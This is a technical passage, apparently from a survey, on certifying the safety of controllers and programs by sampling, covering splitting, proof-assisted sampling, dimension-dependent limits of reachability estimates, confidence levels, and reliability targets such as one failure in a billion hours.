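1. Draw, say, 1,000 states from P and run a rollout from each.
2. Set the first cut-off so that the 100 rollouts with the smallest margins fall below it.
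3. Copy those 100 states until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy by small random steps that follow P but stay below the cut-off.
4. Repeat from the second step until the cut-off reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

A failure region with probability mass 10⁻⁶ takes about 6,000 rollouts if each copy moves once per level. In practice, the copies need several moves to spread out, so the number of rollouts is several times higher, but still far below the million that plain sampling needs on average to see one failure.

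*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) applies a version of the method to random traffic, estimating how often automated cars collide on a three-lane road shared with human drivers. Some systems have no obvious margin to split on, particularly those that combine continuous motion with discrete events. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a tool, hpnmg, that automatically constructs a suitable score for such models.

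In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues compared splitting, plain sampling and their own method, neural bridge sampling. Each method had the same simulation budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs depending on the problem. Neural bridge sampling replaces splitting's sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, follows the gradient of the margin towards failure, and trains a neural network to reshape the space so that samples can move around it more easily. The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials, where a value of 1 means that the typical error was as large as the probability being estimated.

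| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |

The rockets had to land on a pad in gusty wind, modeled with 100 random numbers. Splitting reduced the error by a factor of about 34 for the first rocket and six for the second. In the mountain car, a standard toy problem, a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Its controller was formally proven to succeed from a range of starting positions at zero speed, but Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed. Here splitting did worse than plain sampling. The failure region had a very irregular shape, and small random steps explored it poorly.

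Splitting can also miss a failure region. The procedure keeps the states with the smallest margins, so it works well when margins fall gradually towards a failure. If a small failure region lies among states with wide margins, the procedure discards the states around it at the first level, and later samples probably never reach it. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can therefore underestimate the risk without detection, just as a bad proposal can.

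### Proving most of the set safe and sampling the rest

Weighted sampling was limited by the part of S outside the suspected failure region, where the tester still relied on ordinary draws. A proof can eliminate that part. If a solver proves that S is safe except for a remaining region of mass w, then P(F) is w times the failure rate inside the remaining region. To certify P(F) ≤ ε, the tester only has to show that this rate is at most ε/w. By the zero-failure rule, that takes

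N ≈ w ln(1/β)/ε

rollouts, all drawn from the remaining region. The sample budget falls by a factor of 1/w.

In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) developed this idea for computer programs in a tool called DiSE. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 0.05, sampling alone needs 3 billion runs without a failure. Proving all but a thousandth of the probability mass safe reduces this to 3 million runs, and proving all but a millionth safe reduces it to 3,000.

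The worked example is a small safety monitor that takes a whole number x as input. Each value of x is 10% less likely than the one before, so large values are rare. If x is below 50, the monitor always returns "safe". A fault can occur only if x is 50 or more and a further condition holds, and that condition may be too complicated for the solver.

DiSE first runs the program on a few random inputs, nearly all of which are below 50. It then uses the solver to prove that every input below 50 follows the same path through the program. That region has mass 0.9943, computed from the formula for the input distribution, so one query resolves all but w = 0.0057 of the probability mass. The solver can't determine what the program does in the remaining region, so DiSE draws inputs only from there. Sampling from the whole distribution would reach that region about once in 175 draws. By the zero-failure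 rule at β = 0.05, certifying a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ takes about 17,000 runs inside the region, compared with three million from the whole distribution.

DiSE keeps a list of regions and repeatedly chooses between splitting one for the solver and sampling inside one. It picks the action expected to reduce uncertainty most relative to the computation it requires. At any moment, the error of its estimate is at most the statistical error in the sampled regions plus the total mass of the regions it has neither sampled nor proved. Ordinary confidence intervals would be invalid because DiSE uses its results to decide when to stop, so it uses slightly wider intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

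The benefit depends on the program. Ray and Thakkar tested 126 programs from a software verification competition with a budget of 2,000 runs each. DiSE determined the failure rate exactly for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a purely symbolic method. DiSE gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on 64 programs, and sampling gave the narrower one on the other 62. Sampling's median interval was narrower. DiSE did much better at determining whether a failure rate lay above or below a nearby threshold. On a program with a rate of 0.0067, it needed about 520 runs however close the threshold was, whereas plain sampling gave no answer after 200,000 runs once the threshold was within 0.0005 of the rate.

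DiSE handles only deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so it can't analyse the three vehicles. But the calculation applies to any safe set that engineers can partly prove safe. Two vehicles approach each other at a speed of at most 1.2, so a pair that starts more than 0.25 + 1.2T apart can't collide before the horizon T. If all three pairs start that far apart, the starting state needs no rollout. To sample the remaining region, the tester can draw states from the whole of S and discard those already proved safe. This adds little computation, because drawing a state takes much less than simulating a run.

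How many rollouts this saves depends on how much the proof covers. Proving half of S safe only halves the number of rollouts, and reducing it a thousandfold requires a proof for 99.9% of the mass. Deterministic methods struggle to produce such proofs in high dimensions.

### Enumerating safe regions by sampling

Sampling can also show where the safe states are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, divide a neural network's input space into boxes. Computing the exact safe region is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so they test each box on random points. Their method, ε-ProVe, accepts a box as safe if all n sampled points give safe outputs, marks it as unsafe if none do, and otherwise cuts it in half and tests both halves. It stops when the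 boxes reach a minimum size. (The ε in the name refers to this size, not to the violation level.)

Each accepted box has its own PAC certificate from the zero-failure rule. Marzari and colleagues wanted at least 99.5% of every box to be safe, with 99.9% confidence for all the boxes together. For 10,000 boxes, this limits each box's chance of passing wrongly to about 10⁻⁷, which requires about 3,200 points per box under the rule. They used 3,500. Their theorem accounts only for the boxes that the method returns, but any box tested can pass by luck, including those too small to split further. With 3,500 points per box, the 99.9% confidence holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

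On a network with two inputs, the method found 335 safe boxes in 0.4 seconds. They covered 78.5% of the input space, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. For a navigation network with 22 inputs, the boxes covered 64.7% in about a minute, and a sampling estimate gave 67.6%. In two other cases, the method classified the whole input space as safe, and a formal verifier confirmed it.

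A list of boxes limits the failures in every part of the set, since no accepted box can be more than 0.5% unsafe. A single bound on the mass of F does not do this. But 0.5% is loose compared with the 10⁻⁵ bound that Lin and Bansal certified for the three vehicles. Reaching 10⁻⁵ in every box would take about 1.6 million points per box.

Cutting boxes in half can also produce thousands of small pieces. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reduce the number by training a set of random decision trees on labelled samples and using the boxes the trees produce. They test most candidate boxes on fresh points, but accept a box without further testing if it already contains enough training samples, all with the desired output. The box was fitted to those same samples, so the zero-failure rule doesn't strictly apply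 to it.

This weakness doesn't matter when a proof follows. Clement and colleagues used the tree method to map the regions where their neural safety certificates violated the required conditions. They ran an exact check on every state drawn from these regions before training on it, and a mixed-integer solver did the final verification. A bad box therefore wastes some samples but can't make the finished certificate wrong.

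They also compared the method with a local search that follows the network's gradient to individual violations. The table gives the share of truly safe states that the verified set contained, and the average total time.

| System | Local search | Time | Enumeration | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 97 min | 94.6% | 21 min |
| Racing car | none | over 150 min | 61.6% | 29 min |
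| Cart and pole | 45.9% | 139 min | 45.0% | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 133 min | 69.9% | 29 min |

Local search tends to find violations close to where it started, so it can report none when some remain elsewhere. The slow solver then finds one, and another round of training begins. Enumeration was faster on every system, but it didn't enlarge the verified set for the cart and pole. The violations there have curved boundaries, which axis-aligned boxes fit badly, and many of the sampled states were useless for training.

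## How small a failure region can random sampling detect?

A test of N random states will probably hit a failure region whose probability mass is several times 1/N, and will often miss a smaller one. Engineers may also want to know how wide an undetected region could be, meaning how far a vehicle's position or heading would have to change to leave it. In high dimensions, a region can be wide and still have very little mass.

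### Mass and width

Suppose the tester samples uniformly from S, a unit cube with d axes, and F is a smaller cube inside it with side s. A random state falls in F only if all d coordinates land in their failing ranges, each with probability s, so F has mass s^d. In nine dimensions, a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ allows a failing cube with a side of 0.36. Running ten times as many tests, for ε = 10⁻⁵, only reduces the side to 0.28, which is 100 degrees on an axis that covers every heading a vehicle can have.

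The last column of the table gives the number of failure-free rollouts needed to exclude a failing cube of side 0.1 at β = 10⁻³.

| d | Side at mass 10⁻⁴ | Side at mass 10⁻⁵ | Mass at side 0.1 | Rollouts for side 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 10⁻² | 688 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 10⁻⁴ | 69,075 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion |

At a thousand rollouts per second, the two-dimensional test takes less than a second and the nine-dimensional one takes 80 days.

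The mass depends on how many coordinates have to match, which can be fewer than d. If a system fails whenever two particular coordinates lie in ranges of width 0.1, whatever the other seven are, the failure region has mass 0.01 and 688 rollouts are enough. A collision between two of the three vehicles can depend on more than their own six coordinates. The learned controller's steering depends on all nine, so an error in the network may cause a crash only when the third vehicle is in a particular place.

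A failure region can also be long and thin. A slab that restricts one coordinate to 10⁻⁶ of its range and leaves the others free has mass 10⁻⁶ in any dimension. It extends across the whole set, but a million random rollouts all miss it with probability 0.37. Such slabs are plausible for the three vehicles, because their controller might fail only very close to the states where it switches between left and right turns.

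Careful placement of the test states can't eliminate thin gaps. *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (2015) argues that if the cube is cut into N+1 equal parts, N points must leave at least one part empty. The parts can be parallel slabs, so any million tests leave an untested slab about a millionth as thick as the cube.

A PAC certificate needs the same number of rollouts in any dimension because it bounds only the failure region's probability mass. Dimension matters only when someone converts that mass into a width.

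To limit the width of any undetected failure region, a tester must leave no wide gaps between samples. *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* (Reznikov and Saff, 2015) studies the largest distance from any point to its nearest random sample. In a d-dimensional cube with N samples, this distance shrinks roughly as (ln N / N)^(1/d), so halving it in nine dimensions takes more than 512 times as many samples. Coverings based on a Lipschitz constant needed many samples for the same reason. Hitting every box of a given volume is much easier, and *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion* (2017) notes that the number of well-placed points required grows only logarithmically with the dimension.

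### Missed mass and Hausdorff distance

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out when a bound on missed mass also bounds distance. They studied forward reachable sets, here meaning the states a system can occupy at time T after starting in a set A. The tester draws N starting states independently, simulates each until time T, and estimates the reachable set from the N endpoints.

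The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. If the distance between the reachable set and its estimate is at most r, every reachable state is within r of the estimate, and the estimate extends no more than r beyond the reachable set. A bound on missed mass does not guarantee this. Suppose the reachable set is a unit square with a spike 1 unit long and 10⁻⁴ wide. Under uniform sampling, an estimate without the spike misses only about 10⁻⁴ of the mass, but its Hausdorff error is 1, and a collision check using that estimate would miss an obstacle at the tip of the spike.

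Liu and colleagues rule out such cases with three assumptions:

- The starting set has no thin parts. Every point in it belongs to a ball of fixed radius that fits inside the set. (Formally, the set's complement has positive "reach".)
- The equations of motion have a Lipschitz constant L, so two runs that start a distance δ apart end at most e^(LT) δ apart.
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

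Now take any reachable state y and the ball of radius r around it. Every run that starts within e^(−LT) r of y's own starting state ends in that ball. By the first assumption, at least a fraction 2^(−d) of this smaller ball of starting states lies in A. For small enough r, the ball around y therefore has mass at least

ρ (e^(−LT) r / 2R₀)^d

where R₀ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as A. An estimate that misses y by more than r leaves out the whole ball around it. So if a certificate bounds the missed mass below this value, no reachable state is more than r from the estimate.

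The required bound is extremely small in high dimensions. If sampling is uniform, r = R₀/20, and the dynamics don't stretch distances, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴ in two dimensions and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in nine.

### The upper and lower bounds

To find a sufficient number of samples, Liu and colleagues cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2 and require every ball to contain an endpoint. With confidence 1−β, every reachable state is within r of an endpoint if

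N ≥ (1/ρ) (4e^(LT) R₀/r)^d [ d ln(8e^(LT) R₀/r) + ln(1/β) ]

This covers one direction of the Hausdorff distance. The other direction is how far the estimate extends beyond the true set, which is zero if the estimate consists only of the endpoints.

They also prove that no method can manage with too few samples. If

N < ½ (e^(LT) R₀/2r)^d ln(1/(2β))

then for every method of estimating the set from independent endpoints, there is some system on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than β.

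The proof uses two starting sets, each a large ball with a small spherical hole, and the holes are in different places. The dynamics enlarge each hole to a radius slightly above 2r, so the two reachable sets are more than 2r apart and no estimate can be within r of both. A sample distinguishes the sets only if it lands where the other set has its hole. If none does, the data are equally likely under both sets, and any method must be wrong about at least one of them.

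Both bounds grow as (e^(LT)/r)^d, but they are far apart. For β = 10⁻³, r = R₀/20, uniform sampling and no stretching, they give:

| d | Some system needs at least | Always enough |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 311 samples | 109,000 samples |
| 9 | 3.1 × 10⁹ samples | 7 × 10¹⁸ samples |

If the dynamics can double distances by time T, the lower bound on the number of samples rises by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 512 in nine. These are worst cases, and a particular system may need far fewer samples.

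*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, allows starting sets with sharp corners and systems whose runs converge. It replaces L with a constant μ that is negative when nearby runs approach each other, and the condition on thin parts with a constant κ, the smallest share of a small ball centred in the starting set that lies inside the set. The number of samples needed then grows as (e^(μT) R₀/r)^d / (ρκ). For a nine-dimensional box, κ is 1/512, the share at a corner, so uniform sampling reaches the region around a corner far less often than an equally wide region in the middle.

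### Experiments in two dimensions

In the first paper, Liu and colleagues tested the bounds on a system that stretches distances along one axis by a factor of e^T and leaves the other axis unchanged. The starting sets were a disc, a triangle and a triangle with rounded corners, all with the same area. They used up to 300,000 samples and repeated each test 50 times. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as both bounds predict for d = 2, and it grew with T. The disc generally had the smallest error and the sharp triangle the largest.

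Another of their tests is relevant to safe sets because failures tend to cluster near the edge. They sampled points in a disc from three distributions, each covering the whole disc. One was uniform, and the densities of the other two fell to zero at the rim, as the second and fourth powers of the distance from it. After a million samples, one estimator's errors were 0.0068, 0.0605 and 0.18 respectively. A tester whose sampling distribution thins out towards the edge of S can therefore miss a wide region there even with a large sample.

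The follow-up tested contraction with a system that spirals inwards. Over two units of time, the error shrank to 13% of its initial value, although a bound based on L allowed it to grow by a factor of 3,800. Contraction helped less when the starting set consisted of nine separate squares. Even after each square had shrunk enough for one sample to cover it, Liu and colleagues needed 45 samples to reach all nine in 95% of trials.

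### Robot arms in four, six and eight dimensions

Liu and colleagues then simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds a joint angle and a joint velocity, so the states have four, six and eight dimensions. The arms started in a small box of states and moved for one second under a weak controller. Their estimate was the convex hull of the endpoints, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

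They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which adjusts the starting states to push their endpoints away from the centre of those already found and towards the edge of the reachable set. The table gives the slope of the error against the number of samples, N, both on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −0.5 means the error falls as 1/√N. The last two columns come from the follow-up, which used a slightly different starting box and a simpler adversarial step.

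| State dimension | Uniform | Adversarial | Uniform, follow-up | Adversarial, follow-up |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | −0.333 | −0.422 |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | −0.253 | −0.287 |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | −0.216 | −0.234 |

Based on the first paper's slopes, halving the error under uniform sampling takes about 12 times as many samples in four dimensions, 27 times in six and 65 times in eight. Under adversarial sampling, the factors are about 7, 13 and 23. At 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% in the first paper, and by 59%, 21% and 13% in the follow-up. With very few samples, it sometimes did worse than uniform sampling because it concentrated on a few extreme directions.

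Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted sampling doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. Their evidence for this is only empirical and comes from one kind of system in three dimensions. Their lower bound doesn't apply to adversarial samples, which are not independent.

The convex hull is also easier to estimate than the reachable set, because it depends only on the outermost states. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) had already bounded the distance to the hull for finite samples. In one two-dimensional example with L = 1, they calculated that 1,400 samples on the boundary of the starting set were enough for the hull, padded by 0.02, to contain the whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁴. But a hull fills in holes and gaps, so it can show a collision with an obstacle that every run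 goes around.

### What carries over to failure regions

These theorems concern forward reachable sets recovered from independent samples, whereas a failure region is a set of starting states. The argument behind the lower bound applies to both, because if N random rollouts all miss a region of any shape, no analysis of the results can distinguish a system that fails there from one that doesn't.

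Failures late in a run of an unstable system can also be especially hard to find by sampling starting states. Suppose a run crashes if it is inside an obstacle of width w at time T. If the dynamics spread runs apart by a factor of e^(LT), the starting states that lead to the obstacle may form a region only e^(−LT) w wide. In nine dimensions, doubling all distances reduces the mass of that region by a factor of 512, although the obstacle stays the same size.

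The tester chooses the starting set and can check its shape, but F is unknown, so the assumption about thin parts doesn't carry over. To convert a bound on the mass of F into a bound on its width, the tester has to assume something about the margin J(x). If J has a Lipschitz constant L and J(x) = −m, every state within a distance m/L of x also fails. A ball with mass 10⁻⁴ has a radius of 0.006 in the two-dimensional unit cube and 0.31 in the nine-dimensional one. With L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, a certificate therefore excludes margins below −0.006 in two dimensions but only those below −0.31 in nine. These limits hold only away from the cube's faces, and near a corner the nine-dimensional figure doubles.

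Liu and colleagues note that the lower bound doesn't cover adaptive sampling or methods that use the model, so proofs and targeted searches may find or rule out failure regions that independent sampling can't.

### A wall that the test never touched

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a case in which a rarely sampled region did a lot of damage. A language model writes a program, called a world model, that predicts how a system moves. A planner simulates many action sequences in this program, takes the first action of the best one, then plans again. Before use, the program must correctly reproduce every step of 40 rollouts with random actions.

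One test system is a cart on a track, with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. The wall is a "mode", a condition under which the system follows a different rule. In this case, the cart stops. When the wall is at position 8, only 1.14% of random rollouts touch it, so all 40 rollouts in the test miss it with probability 0.9886⁴⁰, or 0.63. If they all miss, a program that omits the wall but is otherwise correct passes the test.

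The planner fails with such a program because the simulated cart passes through the wall to the large reward. The planner therefore keeps driving right, and the real cart stayed pinned against the wall in all 20 test episodes. The average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 when the same planner used the true equations. A pendulum with a hard stop and a four-dimensional system with two sticky patches gave the same result.

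Aguilar Martín also had two sizes of GPT-5.4 write the cart programs. Ten of the 20 samples contained no contact with the wall, and the programs both models wrote from those samples passed the test but left the cart pinned. From the other ten samples, both models worked out the exact rule for the wall. Contact was not enough in the system with patches, where the models had to infer a two-dimensional region. None of the 156 attempts based on samples with contacts recovered that region's rule.

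This is consistent with a PAC bound. By the zero-failure rule at β = 0.05, 40 clean rollouts support only the claim that at most 7.2% of random rollouts would reveal an error, and the true figure was 1.14%. The bound applies to random rollouts, but the planner ran into the wall every time. Reducing the chance of missing the wall to one in a thousand would take 603 random rollouts. A stricter tolerance for prediction errors would not help, because the program makes no errors away from the wall.

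Smoothness would make such an error easier to detect. If the true dynamics and the program both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a prediction error of size η at one point stays above a tolerance τ throughout a ball of radius (η−τ)/(2L) around it. A wall that stops the cart instantly has no finite L, so a program that omits it can be wrong in an arbitrarily small region. Aguilar Martín calculated that the cart test could rule out an error as large as the one caused by omitting the wall for any L up to 5.77, but only in a region that contained 1.9% of the planner's queries to the program.

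### When a missed region does not matter

If the starting states in use follow the distribution that the tester sampled, a region with negligible mass rarely causes a failure, however wide it is. The chance of failure is at most ε per start, and a wide cube and a thin slab of equal mass are equally likely to cause a crash. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the system starts. At ε = 10⁻⁵, a thousand independent starts have at most about a 1% chance of any failure, but a fleet that makes ten million starts could have a hundred failures.

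Aguilar Martín proves a related result for planners that doesn't require the two distributions to match. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error in the program changes the expected return by at most the probability that the planner queries the program where it is wrong. A second type of planner rarely simulated runs that crossed the wall and lost almost no return. But that planner had no information about the wall either, and its limited search could just as easily miss real rewards. In the system with patches, a program could also be wrong about the inside of a patch without affecting the return, because the system stops before entering and neither real nor simulated runs get there.

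The reply fails when the system in use reaches the missed region far more often than the test did. An opponent could steer it there, or ordinary operation could be concentrated there. The error itself can also draw a planner to the region. This happened with the cart, which touched the wall in 1.14% of random rollouts but in every episode under the planner.

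## What does a confidence level mean for a high-dimensional system?

Lin and Bansal certified with confidence 1−10⁻¹⁶ that the failure region F makes up at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ of a set for the three vehicles. In testing, 731 rollouts from that set ended in collisions, so the probability that the set is free of failures is zero. The certificate is still almost certainly correct, because it allows for failures in that small fraction of the set.

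### Two probabilities about different things

β concerns the draw of the test sample. If a large number of testers each repeated the test on the same set, on average at most a fraction β of them would report an ε below the true mass of F. The violation level ε concerns a state drawn after the test. If the bound is true, that state lies in F with probability at most ε.

The two are easy to mix up. In the caption to their plot of these results, Lin and Bansal use "confidence" for both 1−β (90%) and 1−ε (99.979%). The result means that, with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

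Raising the confidence level from 90% to 1−10⁻¹⁶ makes a false bound 10¹⁵ times less likely, yet it increases ε only from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering ε is much harder than raising confidence. More rollouts can't be expected to bring ε below the set's true failure rate, so Lin and Bansal had to shrink the set to certify ε = 10⁻⁴ with the same learned function.

The dimension d affects neither probability, so a confidence of 1−10⁻¹⁶ means the same in nine dimensions as in one. But the new state is more likely to have an extreme coordinate when there are more dimensions. If S is a cube, a uniform draw has at least one coordinate within 5% of either end of its range with probability 0.19 in two dimensions and 0.61 in nine. A bound on the failing share of a nine-dimensional set therefore mostly concerns states with at least one extreme coordinate.

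β is also not the probability that a particular certificate is false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate sets at β = 0.05, each on its own sample, and only ten of them really meet the required violation level. Up to 5% of the other 990 pass by luck, or about 50 sets, so as many as five in six of the certificates could be false. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, the expected number of false certificates is at most about 10⁻¹³.

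### Coverage on average and coverage for one sample

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over samples, which is called marginal coverage. For a particular sample, the share of new states that score at or below the threshold can be lower than the guaranteed level.

For example, with 99 calibration rollouts and a threshold at the 95th smallest score, marginal coverage is 95%. But coverage is below 95% for 44% of such calibration sets, and below 90% for 2.5% of them. A tester who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% must raise the threshold to the 98th smallest score, which leaves only one score above it.

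The difference shrinks as the sample grows. Dietrich and colleagues calculated that keeping coverage within five percentage points of 95%, with β = 10⁻⁹, takes 1,047 samples, and that keeping it within half a point takes 72,347. For the three vehicles, the marginal figure is 99.980%, almost the same as the 99.979% that holds with 90% confidence.

### The chance that the next state fails

A tester can combine ε and β into a single probability that covers both the test and one later start. A new state can fail in two ways. Either the bound is true and the state happens to lie in F, which has probability at most ε, or the bound is false, which has probability at most β. So

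P(the set passes the test and the next state fails) ≤ ε + β

At β = 10⁻¹⁶ the second term is negligible. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05 the sum is 0.0501, nearly all of it from β.

That figure is very cautious, because it assumes that every start fails if the bound is false. For a single set tested with the zero-failure rule, the chance of N clean rollouts followed by a failure gives a better figure. If F has mass p, this chance is p(1−p)^N, which is largest at p = 1/(N+1), where it is about 0.37/N. The rule requires 29,956 rollouts at ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05, so the chance is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for any p.

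Both results describe the situation before the test. They don't give the chance of failure for a set that has already passed, which also depends on how common bad sets were among the candidates.

### Choosing among candidate sets

The binomial bound holds only if the tester fixes S before drawing the sample, but every cut-off on a learned value function gives another candidate for S. Lin and Bansal plotted ε for a range of cut-offs and used the plot to argue for the set with volume 0.81.

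If a tester computes a bound for each of m candidate sets on the same sample, the chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as mβ. The tester may well pick the set with the false bound, because a lucky sample makes a set look better than it is. With 20 candidates and β = 0.05, mβ equals 1, so the selected bound guarantees nothing. Even if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 slightly substandard sets passes could be 0.64. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, comparing a thousand cut-offs raises the chance of a false bound to at most 10⁻¹³, so selection barely weakens Lin and Bansal's result.

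As with repeated rounds of testing, the remedy is to divide β among the m candidates and test each at β/m. Under the zero-failure rule with β = 0.05, each of 20 candidates needs twice as many rollouts as a single candidate tested alone.

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) builds this correction into a planner for a wheeled robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. At every point on its route, the robot must be able to retreat to a safe region within eight seconds. Each time the robot detects an obstacle, a neural network predicts a new value function, and the planner searches for the largest set of states from which this retreat is possible.

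The method treats the search as a series of hypothesis tests. For each cut-off, the hypothesis is that the set's failure rate exceeds ε. If n sampled states lie in the set and k of them fail, the p-value is B(k; n, ε), the highest probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the hypothesis were true. A set passes if its p-value is at most β/m, which is the binomial bound with β divided by m, the number of candidates. The guarantee then holds for all the candidates at once, so the planner can pick the largest set that passes.

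One batch of rollouts is enough to test every candidate set. Because the sets are nested, the planner samples uniformly from the largest, and the states that land in a smaller set are a uniform sample of that set. Sharing rollouts makes the tests dependent, but their error probabilities still add up to at most β.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray used 7,652 rollouts for 30 cut-offs, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. The same formula gives about 6,140 for a single cut-off, so being able to choose among 30 required about 25% more rollouts. Certification took about 0.2 seconds on the coarsest grid. In simulations with disturbances, the planner found a set that passed in all but six of 2,367 attempts. In those six, it used a smaller set that they had certified beforehand on random maps, at ε = 0.005. They checked this fallback set on 4,000 new maps, where the robot arrived too late twice and never hit an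 obstacle.

The correction covers the 30 cut-offs within one search, but the planner certified about 60 sets per run. The chance that at least one certificate in a run is false is therefore up to 6 × 10⁻⁵. That bound is small, but it would not be at β = 0.05.

### Failures over repeated use

ε is a probability per start, and a system in use starts many times. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a terrain warning that sounds too late at a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground. Finding one such combination proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often it will occur across a fleet.

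If the mass of F equals ε, the chance of at least one failure in n independent starts is 1−(1−ε)ⁿ. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, this is 63%. A robot that starts 20 times a day reaches 10,000 starts in 500 days. To keep the chance of failure below 1% over the same number of starts, ε must be about 10⁻⁶. Certifying this at β = 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 37 million rollouts without a failure.

β doesn't grow in the same way. All 10,000 starts rely on one certificate, which is either true or false for all of them, so the overall chance of a failure is at most 1−(1−ε)ⁿ + β. Independence matters too. A deterministic system that always starts from the same state fails either every time or never.

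### Rates near one in a billion per hour

Systems that run for many hours in large numbers need very low failure rates. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

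If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the zero-failure rule applies to hours as it does to rollouts. Showing that λ is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes ln(20)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁹, hours without a failure. For one machine, that is about 340,000 years. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to driverless cars, where showing a failure rate half that of human drivers takes 844 million miles without a failure.

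Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered ways to shorten the test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none sufficient. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, so even 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

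Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help much, because the frequent ones show up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in failure rates for six programs from which testers had removed bugs one at a time. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached by the 40th failure, and 70 times the average it had reached by the 130th.

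Redundancy looks more promising, but someone has to show that the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But if joint failures happened once in 10⁷ hours, engineers would probably see none in a 100-year test and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

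Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that a computer can test quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while a system with one input a month needs 16 days. Certifying a safe set can resemble the second case, because failure probability is counted per starting state and a simulator may run far faster than real time. At a thousand rollouts per second, three billion rollouts would take 35 days. If none failed, they would support a bound of ε = 10⁻⁹ on the failure probability per starting state, at 95% confidence.

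Littlewood and Strigini accepted this point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test software works and correctly recognises failures. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, these doubts matter far more than the sampling error. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that the simulator overlooks some collisions is ten billion times larger than β.

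Industry standards have mostly avoided setting a number. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that gave no numerical requirements for software errors because no available method produced results that deserved enough confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way. By contrast, the British nuclear industry's guidelines in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining protection.

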